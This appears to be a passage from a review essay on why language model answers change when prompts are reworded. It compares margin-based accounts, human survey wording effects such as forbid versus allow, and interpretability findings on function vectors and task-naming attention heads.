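With s = 0.5 as before, a "yes" with a margin of 2 now has a 46% chance of becoming "no", up from 0.003%. A "no" with the same margin has about a 0.001% chance of becoming "yes". So an answer that random shifts would rarely flip may flip easily if the edit pushes in a particular direction.

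In some of the results, almost all the changed answers moved in the same direction. When Wang and colleagues introduced the passage as "possibly related to the image", Qwen2-VL-7B changed 30.0% of its answers on one benchmark, and its share of "yes" answers fell by 29.9 points, so nearly every change must have been from "yes" to "no". LLaVA's results on the same benchmark don't fit the rule as well. The fitted line predicts a fall in its share of "yes" answers, but the share rose by 2.3 points.

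Wang and colleagues then tried to undo the shift by calculating (m_new − b)/a, with a and b estimated on separate questions. This removed 53% to 63% of LLaVA's flips on four benchmarks, and values estimated on one benchmark worked about as well on the other three. The size of the original effect is uncertain because LLaVA's flip rate on the object questions is 2.3% in the paper's main results but 16.6% in the correction test, for what appears to be the same kind of prompt. Still, if a single linear correction can reverse more than half of the flips, most of the disturbance wasn't noise.

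Their explanation starts from attention. A model divides a fixed amount of attention among the parts of its input, so added text takes some away from the picture and the question. If the original input keeps a share λ, then to a first approximation

m_new ≈ λ × m_old + (1 − λ) × m_text

where m_text is the margin that the added text would produce by itself. For LLaVA on the object questions, λ would be 0.55 and m_text about −2.3, as though the Wikipedia passage were a witness that favoured "no". The derivation assumes that the attention scores of the original words hardly change, and Wang and colleagues don't claim to have established the cause.

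Adding a passage also differs from rewording a request. The researchers introduced the passage as possibly related to the picture, which gave the models a reason to consider it, so part of the effect is a response to the prompt's content. The plain version, without that introduction, comes closer to preserving the request's meaning, and it changed only 3% to 4% of Qwen2-VL-7B's answers.

### What determines the size of the shift

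The margin formula takes s as given. Liu and Chu try to explain where it comes from, using the vectors that a model computes between its input and its output. Call the vector for the original prompt h₀ and the one for the reworded prompt h₁, and let Δh be the difference. If Δh is small, a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curved function with a straight line near one point, gives

Δ log P(y) ≈ ∇log P(y) · Δh

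The gradient ∇log P(y) lists how fast the log probability of the next token y changes as each number in the vector changes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of the result can't exceed the product of the two lengths:

|Δ log P(y)| ≤ ‖∇log P(y)‖ × ‖Δh‖

Subtracting the runner-up's equation from the leading answer's gives the change in the margin, Δm ≈ ∇m · Δh. So a rewording changes the margin a lot if it moves the vector far in a direction to which the margin is sensitive.

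Liu and Chu calculated the bound for small models, with at most 4 billion parameters, using 12 prompt templates. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between the vectors for equivalent prompts grew from nearly 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the last ones. The gradient shrank, but the product of the distance and the gradient still increased. In an image classifier they trained for comparison, the vectors for pictures of the same kind of object moved closer together through most of the network. They conclude that language models are sensitive to wording because they disperse prompts with the same meaning instead of clustering them.

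The evidence for dispersal is weak. For the image classifier, Liu and Chu scaled every vector to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 means they didn't do this for the language model. Vectors in language models usually get longer from layer to layer, and the distance between two of them then grows even if the angle stays the same. To show that a model fails to group prompts by meaning, Liu and Chu would also have to compare these distances with those between prompts that ask for different things.

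A high upper bound also doesn't mean the actual change is large. The product equals ‖∇log P(y)‖ × ‖Δh‖ × cos θ, where θ is the angle between the gradient and the shift. In a space with about 3,000 dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02, so the actual change could be about a fiftieth of the bound. The change in the output is also a single number, however many layers there are. If the approximation held at every layer, the lowest bound would limit that number, no matter how much the others grew.

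The same measurements are more useful for comparing edits. In one of the larger models, typos moved the vectors furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by paraphrases that replaced one to three words. Typos break words into unfamiliar tokens, while these paraphrases leave most tokens unchanged. The order matches the *Brittlebench* results, where word-level errors lowered most models' accuracy far more than paraphrases did. Within each model family, models with a lower average bound also scored lower on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity.

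Liu and Chu report that in all but the two smallest GPT-2 models, the template explained more of the variation in the next token's logit than the question did. But the model's answer depends on the gaps between the options' logits. If a template adds 3 to every option's logit, the gaps stay the same. The finding would bear on flips only if it held for those gaps, so it is weaker evidence for loose coupling than it may seem.

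To test whether Δh causes the sensitivity, the researchers made the two prompts' vectors identical at a chosen layer, and sensitivity consistently fell. This confirms that the difference in output passes through these vectors, which was nearly certain already. The intervention doesn't give developers a remedy, because someone must first decide which wording's vector is right to copy.

Qin and colleagues, who tested 50 models, look instead at how words combine. A standard definition of an interaction, borrowed from game theory, shows the idea. Let v(S) be the margin when the model sees only the words in the set S. The interaction between two words is what they contribute together beyond their separate effects:

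I(a, b) = v(a, b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(none)

Suppose a film review contains "not good", and the margin for "positive" over "negative" is 2 with only "good", −0.5 with only "not", −1.5 with both and 0 with neither. The interaction is −1.5 + 0.5 − 2 + 0 = −3, which represents the reversal that "not" produces. The two separate effects and the interaction add up to the full margin, 2 − 0.5 − 3 = −1.5. If rewording changed the effect of "good" to 3 and the interaction to −4, the margin would still be −1.5, and comparing outputs would not reveal the change. This is why Qin and colleagues regard outputs as too coarse a measure. However, changes that cancel out do no harm to someone who relies only on the answer, unless another edit stops them from cancelling.

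### What close decisions leave unexplained

The margin account predicts which items will flip, but it doesn't explain why a rewording that preserves meaning moves the score at all. If such rewordings didn't move the score (s = 0), even the closest decisions would never flip. Close decisions therefore only determine where sensitivity to surface form becomes visible, which is compatible with the weak form of loose coupling.

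A wide margin doesn't prove that the model is using the instruction, either, since "pull" could lead "shove" just because "push" and "pull" often occur together. To measure how much the instruction contributes, a researcher has to reverse it and see how far the margin moves. Suppose that "pull" leads by 3 when the prompt asks for an antonym and trails by 2 when it asks for a synonym. The change in meaning moved the margin by 5, ten times the typical shift of 0.5 from a paraphrase. If the margin had moved by only 0.6, the instruction's meaning would have had hardly more influence than its wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues advise comparing each change of meaning with a paraphrase, and this ratio does so using scores instead of answers.

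Studies of margins also mostly measure the choice of a single token, such as an option letter or "yes". A model that reasons before it answers makes thousands of such choices, and many of them are near ties between equally good words. If 20 tokens in a reply each had a 34% chance of changing, the text would almost certainly change, but the final answer might not, because different lines of reasoning can reach the same conclusion. For these models, the margin at the first token is a poor predictor of whether the final answer will change.

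Flips on items with wide margins would be more serious evidence of loose coupling, but they require larger shifts. Under the formula, s would have to be about 0.86 for 1% of items with a margin of 2 to flip, and about 1.56 for 10% to flip. The clearest candidate is Sclar and colleagues' stereotype test, where two colons consistently shifted the scores towards wrong labels. Those shifts must have been large unless almost every item was a near tie.

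Rewording a prompt could cause a confident flip in two ways, which have different implications for loose coupling. It might shift the scores by a large amount while the model continues to do the same task. Or it might make the model do a different task from the one requested, in which case the new answer could be confident and correct for that different task. The spread of the shifts can help distinguish these cases. If s is generally large, rewordings would produce shifts of all sizes, whereas a change of task would mean that most rewordings have small effects and a few have very large ones.

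## People given the same rewordings

Survey researchers have known since the 1940s that people's answers depend on how a question is worded. If people can understand a question and still answer it differently when it is reworded, a similar change in a language model's answers doesn't show that the answers are unrelated to the question's meaning. How much of models' brittleness this comparison can explain depends on whether the same rewordings change both people's and models' answers, and for the same reasons.

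### "Forbid" and "not allow"

In an experiment that Rugg published in 1941, a random half of the sample was asked whether public speeches against democracy should be forbidden, and the other half was asked whether they should be allowed. Holleman, Kamoen and colleagues (2016) report in *Positive vs. Negative* that 54% of the first group would forbid the speeches, but 75% of the second would not allow them.

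If "forbid" and "not allow" meant the same to everyone, the two percentages should match, apart from chance differences between the halves. If each person has a fixed yes-or-no answer to each question, 46% would say no to forbidding and 75% would say no to allowing, so at least 21% would say no to both. Later experiments on other topics had mixed results, and a few found the opposite effect, but a meta-analysis that Holleman and colleagues cite found that the asymmetry holds overall for political yes-or-no questions.

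Saying no to both "forbid" and "allow" questions isn't necessarily a contradiction. *Not forbidding isn't allowing*, which presents four experiments with 1,008 German adults, attributes the forbid/allow asymmetry to indifferent people, who don't want to endorse either a ban or permission. Holleman (1999), in *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, asks whether the verb changes the attitude a person calls to mind or only how the person turns that attitude into an answer. Experiments in *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* support the second explanation, because people with similar attitudes expressed them differently on the two questions.

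A simple model shows how this could work. Let x be how favourably a person views the speeches, and suppose that x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Rugg's percentages then fit these two rules:

yes to "forbid" if x < 0.10

yes to "allow" if x > 0.67

The 21% of people between the two cut-offs say no to both questions. Changing the verb moves the cut-off without changing anyone's attitude. This is a human version of the margin account with a steady bias, because only people near the cut-offs answer inconsistently, and they all do so in the same direction.

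The effect can also be very small. Holleman and colleagues tested it on a website that advised voters before a 2014 municipal election in Utrecht. The 31,112 users in the analysis rated their agreement with political statements on a five-point scale. For six statements with word pairs such as "allow" and "ban", average support for the thing in question was 3.03 with the positive wording and 3.08 with the negative one. The researchers report a standardized effect of 0.13, calculated by dividing by the spread between questions. Dividing by the spread of individual answers gives about 0.04. By their measure, the effect was 0.39 among users with the least education and political interest, and 0.06 among those with the most. They suggest that the effect may have been smaller than in most surveys because the scale was finer and the users were motivated.

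Rugg's respondents presumably understood the question, yet the verb affected their answers. So a change of answer under rewording doesn't prove that a person or a model lacks understanding, or that they have it. We have separate evidence that people understand instructions, such as the finding by Webson and colleagues that most people follow misleading instructions literally. A model needs to pass its own responsiveness test before we can conclude the same about it.

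### Survey questions for nine models

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, made the first systematic comparison between models and these findings about people. They built 2,578 pairs of original and altered questions from opinion questions in a Pew Research Center survey. In 739 pairs, the alteration was one of five that shift people's answers. In the other 1,839, it was a type of misspelling that should not change people's answers: a few wrong letters, two swapped letters in a word, or scrambled letters in the middle of a word.

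Nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 families answered each question 50 times. The table gives the average shift in percentage points for three of the models. A positive number means a shift in the direction people usually shift, and "ns" means the shift was not statistically significant.

| Alteration | What people tend to do | Llama 2 70B, base | Llama 2 70B, chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
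| Question invites agreement ("Wouldn't you agree that...?") | Agree more | 7.3 | 11.1 | 5.5 |
| "Allow" becomes "forbid" | Refuse to allow more often than they forbid | −42.2 | 4.0 (ns) | 25.3 |
| Options in reverse order | Favour options near the top | 5.1 | −0.5 (ns) | −2.7 (ns) |
| "Don't know" added | Choose the middle option less | 2.4 | 1.6 | −11.9 |
| Middle option removed | Choose the mild options on either side more | 12.2 | 26.5 | 25.0 |

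No model matched people on all five alterations, and every model shifted significantly under at least one kind of misspelling. The base version of Llama 2 70B came closest. According to the paper's text, misspellings shifted its answers in three of the five sets of questions, but the full results show only one significant shift.

That model's −42.2 on "allow" and "forbid", which looks like the human bias in reverse, could come from a strong preference for the first option, or for "yes", without any reaction to the word "forbid". In the published examples of these questions, option A is always "Yes". A model that always chose A would answer that everything should be both allowed and forbidden, and would score −100.

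GPT-3.5 Turbo's shift of 25.3 points is close to Rugg's 21, but scrambling the letters inside words moved its answers to the same set of questions by 23.2 points. Yang, Levy and colleagues recommend that a change of meaning should have to move answers more than a comparable harmless edit does. By that standard, the 25.3-point shift is poor evidence that the model has the human bias.

All three models matched people most clearly when the middle option was removed. Anyone who would have chosen that option must then choose another, and the mild options on either side are the closest in meaning. Almost any respondent who uses the content of the options will shift this way, so the result shows that the models respond to that content more than it shows that they share a human quirk.

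The study's evidence about people also has weaknesses. Tjuatja and colleagues tested no people and relied on the direction of effects in earlier surveys. Their evidence that misspellings are harmless comes from research on word recognition, which doesn't show that scrambled text leaves people's opinions unchanged. Some of the 40 "allow" and "forbid" pairs also change more than the verb. In one pair, the question changes from whether it is good for American colleges to accept international students to whether colleges should be forbidden from accepting them. A person could consistently answer no to both.

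### Human feedback and uncertainty

Some of the models, including the chat versions of Llama 2, had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards replies people prefer. The chat versions' answers generally shifted less than the base versions' when the wording changed in ways that affect people's answers. Misspellings had a larger effect on the chat version in 23 of 29 comparisons, and the effect was 81% larger on average. This training seems to have made the models less like people in both respects.

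However, the number of statistically significant shifts exaggerates the difference. The published averages imply that the researchers tested misspellings on the full question sets for the two smaller chat models but on at most 50 questions per set for the other seven models, and a larger test can detect smaller shifts. The sizes of the shifts are therefore a better guide than the number that were significant.

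Tjuatja and colleagues also checked whether models shift more when they are less certain. They measured uncertainty from the 50 answers to each original question:

uncertainty = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ / log₂ n

where pᵢ is the share of answers that chose option i, and n is the number of options. The result is 0 if all the answers are the same and 1 if they are spread evenly. The paper reports no relation between uncertainty and the size of the shift in seven of the nine models, and a weak positive one in the other two.

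The full results are more mixed. The chat version of Llama 2 70B had a positive correlation for all five alterations, between 0.20 and 0.50. Some base models had strongly negative ones, such as −0.85 for Llama 2 7B when the options were reversed. In those models, answers shifted most on the questions where the model was most certain, the opposite of what the margin account predicts. A preference for particular letters could explain this. A model that always answers A has zero uncertainty and a wide margin for that letter, but reversing the options changes the content of every answer, so it has no stable opinion.

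The paper contrasts its finding with the idea that people resist wording effects when they are confident, but Holleman and colleagues describe the evidence for that idea as very mixed. Some surveys found larger effects among people with more intense attitudes. The lack of a relation between confidence and wording effects in models is therefore weak evidence that they differ from people.

All nine models date from 2023 or earlier and are far weaker than the leading models of 2026. The researchers also tried GPT-4 but found it extremely difficult to get valid answers from it. Their results show that training on human text doesn't automatically produce human-like shifts, but the specific numbers shouldn't be applied to current models.

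### The same labelling instructions for people and models

In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) gave people and models the same instructions for labelling texts. In the base prompts, they asked how offensive or polite a text was, whether it was ironic, or which emotion it involved. They then made two groups of changes to these prompts, sorted by how they expected people to react.

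The neutral edits, which the researchers expected to matter little to people, changed the order or position of the labels, substituted synonyms in the instruction, introduced typos, changed capitals or punctuation, or turned the question into a command. The sensitive edits replaced the labels with synonyms or with a different scale, added definitions, asked for a confidence score or an explanation, or added phrases such as "Respond fast!"

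Five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters labelled 9,329 texts, with 100 valid answers per text and prompt. For the human part, the researchers sampled texts from the offensiveness and emotion tasks, and used the base prompt and nine altered ones for each task. Ten online workers labelled each sampled text under each prompt, and nobody saw more than one version of a task's instructions.

To compare the labels under an altered prompt with those under the base prompt, the researchers used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of answers with label i under the two prompts, and mᵢ is the average of the two shares, then

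JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ)

This measure is 0 when each label has the same share in both sets of answers. With base-2 logarithms, it is 1 when the two sets have no label in common. Unlike accuracy, it needs no answer key, so it suits judgements on which people reasonably differ.

Across all four tasks, sensitive edits affected every model more on average than neutral edits did. The table shows some of the edits that people also received.

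| Task and edit | Five models, average (range) | People | Significant shift in people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness: one conjunction changed | 0.06 (0.03–0.10) | 0.31 | No |
| Offensiveness: label order reversed | 0.27 (0.18–0.48) | 0.32 | Yes |
| Offensiveness: typo in the labels | 0.23 (0.09–0.51) | 0.29 | No |
| Offensiveness: labels in capitals | 0.25 (0.11–0.45) | 0.30 | No |
| Offensiveness: scale divided differently | 0.47 (0.35–0.57) | 0.35 | Yes |
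| Emotion: one conjunction changed | 0.03 (0.02–0.04) | 0.32 | No |
| Emotion: label order shuffled | 0.21 (0.12–0.25) | 0.29 | No |
| Emotion: typo in the labels | 0.25 (0.14–0.35) | 0.34 | Yes |
| Emotion: labels replaced with synonyms | 0.42 (0.35–0.48) | 0.44 | Yes |
| Emotion: request to be careful | 0.07 (0.04–0.09) | 0.34 | Yes |

Over all 18 altered prompts, the average divergence was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for the models. The higher human figure doesn't mean that people were more brittle, because small groups vary more by chance. When a text divides people evenly between two labels, the share choosing one label has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points in a group of ten, but only 5 in a sample of 100. Two groups of ten will therefore often give noticeably different labels even with identical instructions. Changing one conjunction produced a human divergence of 0.31 or 0.32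 without any significant shift, which suggests that a figure of about 0.3 is mostly chance. Li and colleagues also warn that the small human samples may have raised the human figure.

The comparison is still informative despite the noise. If reversing the offensiveness labels had affected people as much as the average model, the human figure should have been clearly above 0.3, but it was 0.32. This supports the paper's claim that people are less affected by label order. Significance tests still found a shift in the human results with reversed offensiveness labels and another with misspelt emotion labels.

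Those tests may also overstate statistical significance, because they treat all the answers as independent. Each worker labelled 20 texts, so a worker with an unusual idea of what counts as offensive would give 20 related answers. The weaker results, such as the effects of reversing the labels and of asking people to be careful, could reflect which workers were in which group. The shifts under different or reworded labels had much stronger statistical support.

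Li and colleagues also stress that the divergence varied much more from case to case for models (standard deviation 0.14) than for people (0.03). How they selected the prompts explains part of this contrast. For each task, they chose six of the nine altered prompts because these had affected the models most, least or moderately. This spreads out the models' results but not necessarily the people's. Selecting prompts by their effect on people might have made the people look more variable.

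The edits that changed the models' responses more also tended to change people's responses more. The correlation between the human divergence and the models' average divergence, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.7 for each task. For emotions, however, this correlation comes entirely from the edit that replaced the labels, and is about zero without it. People and models clearly both respond to new labels, but the experiment gives little reason to think that the same smaller edits affect both.

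The models and the people also often disagreed about the texts themselves. When a model and the people had the same base prompt, their labels diverged by 0.45 to 0.63. Part of that is again due to small human samples, but the divergence is well above the roughly 0.3 between two groups of people.

### Does a shared pattern imply a shared cause?

The human-like account works best for edits that change the options a respondent can choose from. Replacing "anger" with a near-synonym, or removing the middle of a scale, can give a competent reader a reason to answer differently. When a model's answer also changes, the model is responding to meaning, so it would be a mistake to count the change as brittleness.

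The account works worst for the edits that most clearly leave the request unchanged. Putting the offensiveness labels in capitals produced a divergence of 0.45 in Falcon3-7B but had no detectable effect on people. Deleting two colons reversed LLaMA-2-13B's answers in the stereotype test by Sclar and colleagues, and nobody has shown that it would reverse people's. The account works somewhat better for label order, which can affect both people and models, though it affected most of these models more.

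Survey effects mostly concern opinions, such as views on free speech, where someone without a firm view can reasonably go either way. They are a good comparison for judgement tasks, such as those involving the disputed political texts that Nakamura and colleagues studied, but a poor one for science questions that a model answers correctly under one layout and incorrectly under another. A question like which gas plants absorb has a correct answer, so being unsure of it is different from having no firm opinion.

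Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, warns that similar outputs from people and models may come from different processes. For example, a person may choose the first option in a list because settling for the first acceptable answer saves effort, while a model can favour the same option because of how its attention treats token positions, whatever the option contains.

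These causes can be told apart when the top option is plainly wrong. Someone who settles for the first acceptable answer should then move on, but a preference for a position or a letter would persist. Phi-3-mini's answers to the radiator question from Ok and colleagues look like the second pattern. A model could also pick up a human bias by imitation, without having anything like an indifferent attitude, if its training text reflects people's reluctance to forbid things.

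Lin argues that stronger claims should require more evidence. To claim that a model simulates people, researchers must show that its responses still match people's when the format changes but the thing being measured does not. Lin cites research in which GPT models appeared to have human-like moral preferences, many of which reversed when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)". To claim that a model sheds light on human thinking, researchers also need evidence about its internal computation.

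In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) also compare prompt effects with the effects of questionnaire design, but they draw a more modest lesson. They recommend checking a model's labels across several prompts, models and repeated runs, much as researchers check whether human coders agree. This advice is sound whether or not people's and models' answers change for the same reason.

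The survey research suggests where to look for the cause. If *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* is right, the verb changes how people express their attitude but not the attitude itself. The equivalent in a model would be a rewording that changes the final answer but not the model's representation of the task. Only measurements inside the model can show whether that happens.

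## Measurements inside the model

When rewording a prompt changes a model's answer, researchers check whether the model kept the same task by looking for a representation of the task between the prompt and the answer. The strong form of loose coupling predicts that they will find none, while the weak form predicts one whose strength varies with the wording.

### Attention heads, and how to read and test them

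Each layer of a model contains several attention heads, which run in parallel. Each head has its own learned way of choosing which earlier positions to draw on and what to take from them. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in total.

A head acts by adding a vector to the running total at a position. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, write the step from one layer to the next roughly as

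h_l = h_(l−1) + MLP_l + Σ_j a_lj

where h_l is the vector after layer l, a_lj is the output of head j in that layer, and MLP_l is the output of a component that processes each position separately. Since the contributions add up, a researcher can take out one head's vector and examine it alone.

Researchers can examine an attention head's output with the logit lens, which passes it through the model's output layer as though it were the final vector. The highest-scoring tokens are a rough translation of the head's output into words. When Llama processes "The capital city of Japan is", the top words for one head include "cities" and "towns".

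A word list doesn't show that the rest of the model makes any use of the head's output, and linear probes have the same weakness. Activation patching tests for use by copying internal activity from one run of the model into another. Opiełka and colleagues illustrate it with the prompt "Hot → Cold, Big → Small, Clean → ?" and a corrupted version, "House → Cold, Eagle → Small, Clean → ?", in which the pairs no longer have a consistent relation. They run the model on the corrupted prompt, replace one head's activity with its average activity from intact prompts, and measure

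effect of the head = P(right answer, with the replacement) − P(right answer, without it)

If the replacement raises the probability of "Dirty" from 2% to 12%, the head's effect is 0.10. Averaging over many intact prompts preserves the relation between the words, which the prompts share, and removes the answer to any one prompt.

### Function vectors

Two papers found a compact signal for the task inside the model. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) showed that a model often behaves as if it had compressed the examples in its prompt into a single vector, which then guides its answer to the new question. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) traced a signal of this kind to a small number of attention heads. The sum of these heads' outputs, called a function vector, could make a model carry out the task in ordinary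 text without examples.

Both groups extracted the signal from examples. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, asked whether a written instruction produces the same signal. They had a large Llama model write instructions for about 50 simple tasks, such as "Map a country to its capital city", and kept the five that worked best for each task. They then replaced the instructions with random text of similar probability, a real passage, or an instruction for another task, and patched in activity from the original prompts to find which attention heads mattered.

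On prompts without any instruction, adding the vector from instructions raised the best models' accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. But the heads that mattered for instructions were mostly different from those that mattered for examples. Of the 20 most important heads for each, only 7 were the same in the Llama models with 3 billion parameters, and only 4 in those with 8 billion.

An overlap of four heads is still far more than chance would produce, since two random sets of 20 heads out of 1,024 would share about 0.4 on average (20 × 20/1,024). Instructions and examples therefore partly use the same heads. Davidson and colleagues also found that adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, which is consistent with each carrying something the other lacks. In some models, though, adding the same vector twice helped about as much, so part of the benefit came from a stronger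 signal.

Replacing examples with an instruction is a much bigger change than rewording the instruction. Davidson and colleagues used both short and long instructions, so their experiment also provides some evidence on rewording. The most important heads hardly differed between the two, and the shared heads' activity was more similar between short and long instructions than between instructions and examples. So although the finding is often cited as evidence for separate task representations, it gives little support to the idea that each paraphrase has its own representation.

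Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors also depend on the format of the examples. They tested seven relations, such as antonyms and plurals, in models with up to 72 billion parameters, using English word pairs, pairs in another language, and multiple-choice questions. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when one came from word pairs and the other from multiple-choice questions. The researchers also found heads whose outputs were similar whenever the relation was the same, whatever the format, and called the sum of these heads' outputs a concept vector. In the larger Llama model, the top 20 heads for concept vectors and the top 20 for function vectors had none in common.

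To compare what the two vectors do, they gave the model a prompt that mixed antonym pairs with English–French translations and ended with the word "salty". With no vector added, the model gave the first token of the French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" 2%. The table shows the token whose probability rose most when they added a vector for antonyms.

| Where the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
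|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet" (+56 points) | "sweet" (+49) |
| French word pairs | "su", the start of a French word (+31) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple-choice questions | An opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The model has a representation of "opposite" that is largely independent of format, but it generally affected the output less than function vectors did when the formats matched. On prompts without examples, it had almost no effect. This could be a form of loose coupling, in which the model represents the task abstractly but that representation has little influence on the output.

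However, the formats in this experiment require different answers. A list of French pairs requires a French antonym, and a multiple-choice question requires the label of an option. A signal that leads to a French word or an opening bracket therefore represents part of the request. The experiment shows that function vectors mix the relation with the form of the answer, but not that the vectors change when an edit leaves the request unchanged.

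### Heads that name the task

Function vectors are hard to interpret directly, so researchers infer what task they encode mainly from their effects. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations*, Yang and colleagues looked instead for heads whose output, translated into words, names the task. They call these lexical task heads. They studied 13 models and 17 simple tasks, including antonyms, capital cities, translation and past tenses. Their main results come from the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B.

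For each task they wrote a list of words that describe it, such as "opposite" and "reverse" for antonyms. A head qualifies on a given prompt if at least one of its top ten tokens is on the list. It qualifies for a style of prompt, either instructions or examples, if this happens on at least 10% of prompts in that style. These are some of the outputs from two heads:

| Head | Prompt | Words among its top tokens |
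|---|---|---|
| Layer 16, head 25 | "The capital city of Japan is" | cities, towns |
| Layer 16, head 25 | "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:" | cities, towns |
| Layer 16, head 25 | "The company that produces Mini E is" | companies, firms |
| Layer 13, head 22 | "The antonym of push is" | opposite, reverse |
| Layer 13, head 22 | "narrow: wide; avoid: confront; revoke: grant; push:" | reverse, opposite |
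| Layer 13, head 22 | "dog: dogs; shoe: shoes; mouse:" | multiple |

Both heads pass an internal version of the invariance and responsiveness tests, since their output stays much the same when a list of examples replaces an instruction but changes when the task changes. Neither "city" nor "opposite" appears in the lists of examples, so the heads can't simply be copying those words from the prompt. This partly addresses the worry that a model might react to the word "antonym" without representing the idea of an opposite. Other heads seem to encode the word itself. Yang and colleagues found heads in layers 25 and 26 whose top tokens for "The antonym of push is" were variants of "ant".

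The antonym case is stronger evidence than the capital-city case. "Cities" describes the kind of answer wanted, and a model could get that from a list of cities without working out how each is related to its country. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors often encode the range of possible answers, but that this information wasn't enough to reconstruct the vectors. "Opposite" describes a relation between two words, so a head that produces it from pairs like "narrow: wide" must be drawing on how the words in each pair are related.

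On average, 73% of a task's lexical task heads were the same for instructions and examples, counting only prompts that the model answered correctly. Yang and colleagues chose these heads by the content of their output, while Davidson and colleagues chose heads by their effect on the answer. The two methods pick out largely different heads, so the results don't contradict each other. But selecting heads by content makes their outputs more likely to look alike across prompts, so the overlap needs support from a test of what the heads do.

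Yang and colleagues used activation patching. They started from a prompt that contained no task, such as "Japan:", and copied in the average activity of attention heads from prompts that asked for capital cities. Activity from different wordings of the instruction and activity from examples had similar effects. Depending on the task, the procedure recovered between 10% and 90% of the model's performance. As a control, they copied in activity from prompts for a related task, such as "The currency used in Japan is". This had far less effect, even though the two tasks use some of the same heads.

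The control matters because many heads are useful for almost any task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits, the sets of components that a model relies on for a task, across six tasks and five models. Switching off a task's own circuit of heads and MLPs lowered accuracy about as much as switching off another task's circuit. Finding that two prompts use the same heads is therefore weak evidence that the model represents the same task under both. Yang and colleagues' result is stronger evidence because the same heads carried different signals for different tasks, and only the right signal worked well.

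The researchers multiplied the copied activity by a scaling factor, so the range from 10% to 90% measures the effect the signal can have when amplified, which may be larger than its effect in an ordinary run. At the low end, most of the task information must be somewhere else, perhaps in function vectors or in heads whose output doesn't translate into words.

### From the task to the answer

The answer, "Tokyo", comes from what Yang and colleagues call retrieval heads, not from the lexical task heads. Given "Japan", retrieval heads can bring up many things associated with the country, including "Tokyo", "Japanese" and "kimonos". In the proposed chain, the prompt activates the task heads, their signal narrows what the retrieval heads bring up, and the retrieval heads raise the logit of the answer.

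If this is right, strengthening the task heads' activity should change what the retrieval heads do. The researchers took prompts that had produced wrong answers and replaced the task heads' activity with scaled-up activity from successful prompts. More retrieval heads then had the right answer among their top tokens, and those heads contributed more to that answer's logit. Because the researchers intervened only on the task heads, this is good evidence that the influence runs from task heads to retrieval heads. Not every lexical task head can have this influence, however, because some of those listed for translation are in the model's last layer, too late to affect any retrieval head.

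Given this chain, a defender of the strong form could object that the model might only be associating from two words instead of one, since "Tokyo" goes with both "Japan" and "city". That may describe how some of these answers come about, but the second word reflects what the prompt asks for, and it appears under several wordings, including lists of examples that never mention it. A model whose computation depends on the request in this way is using the request's meaning, in the limited sense that the strong form denies. "City" alone would be a crude signal, since it fits Sydney as well as Canberra when the question is about Australia. But with the instruction about Japan, another head's top tokens were forms of "capital".

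### Why the Bluesmobile came from America

The Bluesmobile is the car in the film *The Blues Brothers*, and its maker is Dodge. Yang and colleagues found that the model could name the maker but sometimes gave one of two wrong answers. One was the film's title, apparently by free association. The other was "America", which it gave after the prompt "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:". In that prompt, "North Korea" could be either the producer of the Hwasong-6, a missile, or its country.

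A simple sum with invented numbers shows how both errors could arise. Suppose that free association alone gives the film a logit of 6, Dodge 4 and America 3. Let p be the strength of the signal for naming the producer and c the strength of the signal for naming the country, and let each add up to 4 to its answer:

z_film = 6

z_Dodge = 4 + 4p

z_America = 3 + 4c

| Prompt | p | c | Film | Dodge | America | Answer |
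|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear request for the producer | 1 | 0 | 6 | 8 | 3 | Dodge |
| Weak signal | 0.3 | 0 | 6 | 5.2 | 3 | The film |
| Misleading example | 0.4 | 1 | 6 | 5.6 | 7 | America |

Without a competing task, Dodge leads the film by 4p − 2, so the answer flips when p falls below 0.5, as it would if a rewording lowered p from 0.6 to 0.4. For a product like Gmail, association alone probably favours the right answer, "Google", and the model would give it however weak the signal was. On this account, wording should matter most where association favours a wrong answer, and an item may pass the invariance test because the model hardly needs the instruction to answer it.

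Three kinds of evidence support the explanation that the signal is too weak. Successful prompts activated more of the task heads than failing ones, and activated them more strongly. Adding examples to a prompt tended to increase the number of active heads and the strength of their output, and in 14 of the 17 tasks the number or strength rose with accuracy. Strengthening the heads' activity in failing prompts also made some of those prompts succeed. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model might accumulate evidence about the task from its prompt in this way, consistent with accounts based on Bayes' rule.

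The first two results are only correlations. Failing prompts may contain harder items as well as worse wordings, and the heads might respond less when the product is obscure. An extra example also gives the model more information, so adding one doesn't preserve the prompt's meaning. The repair experiment is causal, but it used prompts chosen because they had failed, and almost any disturbance would correct some failures that were near ties. Activity from a related task had only a weak effect in the earlier experiment, so disturbance is unlikely to explain all of the repairs.

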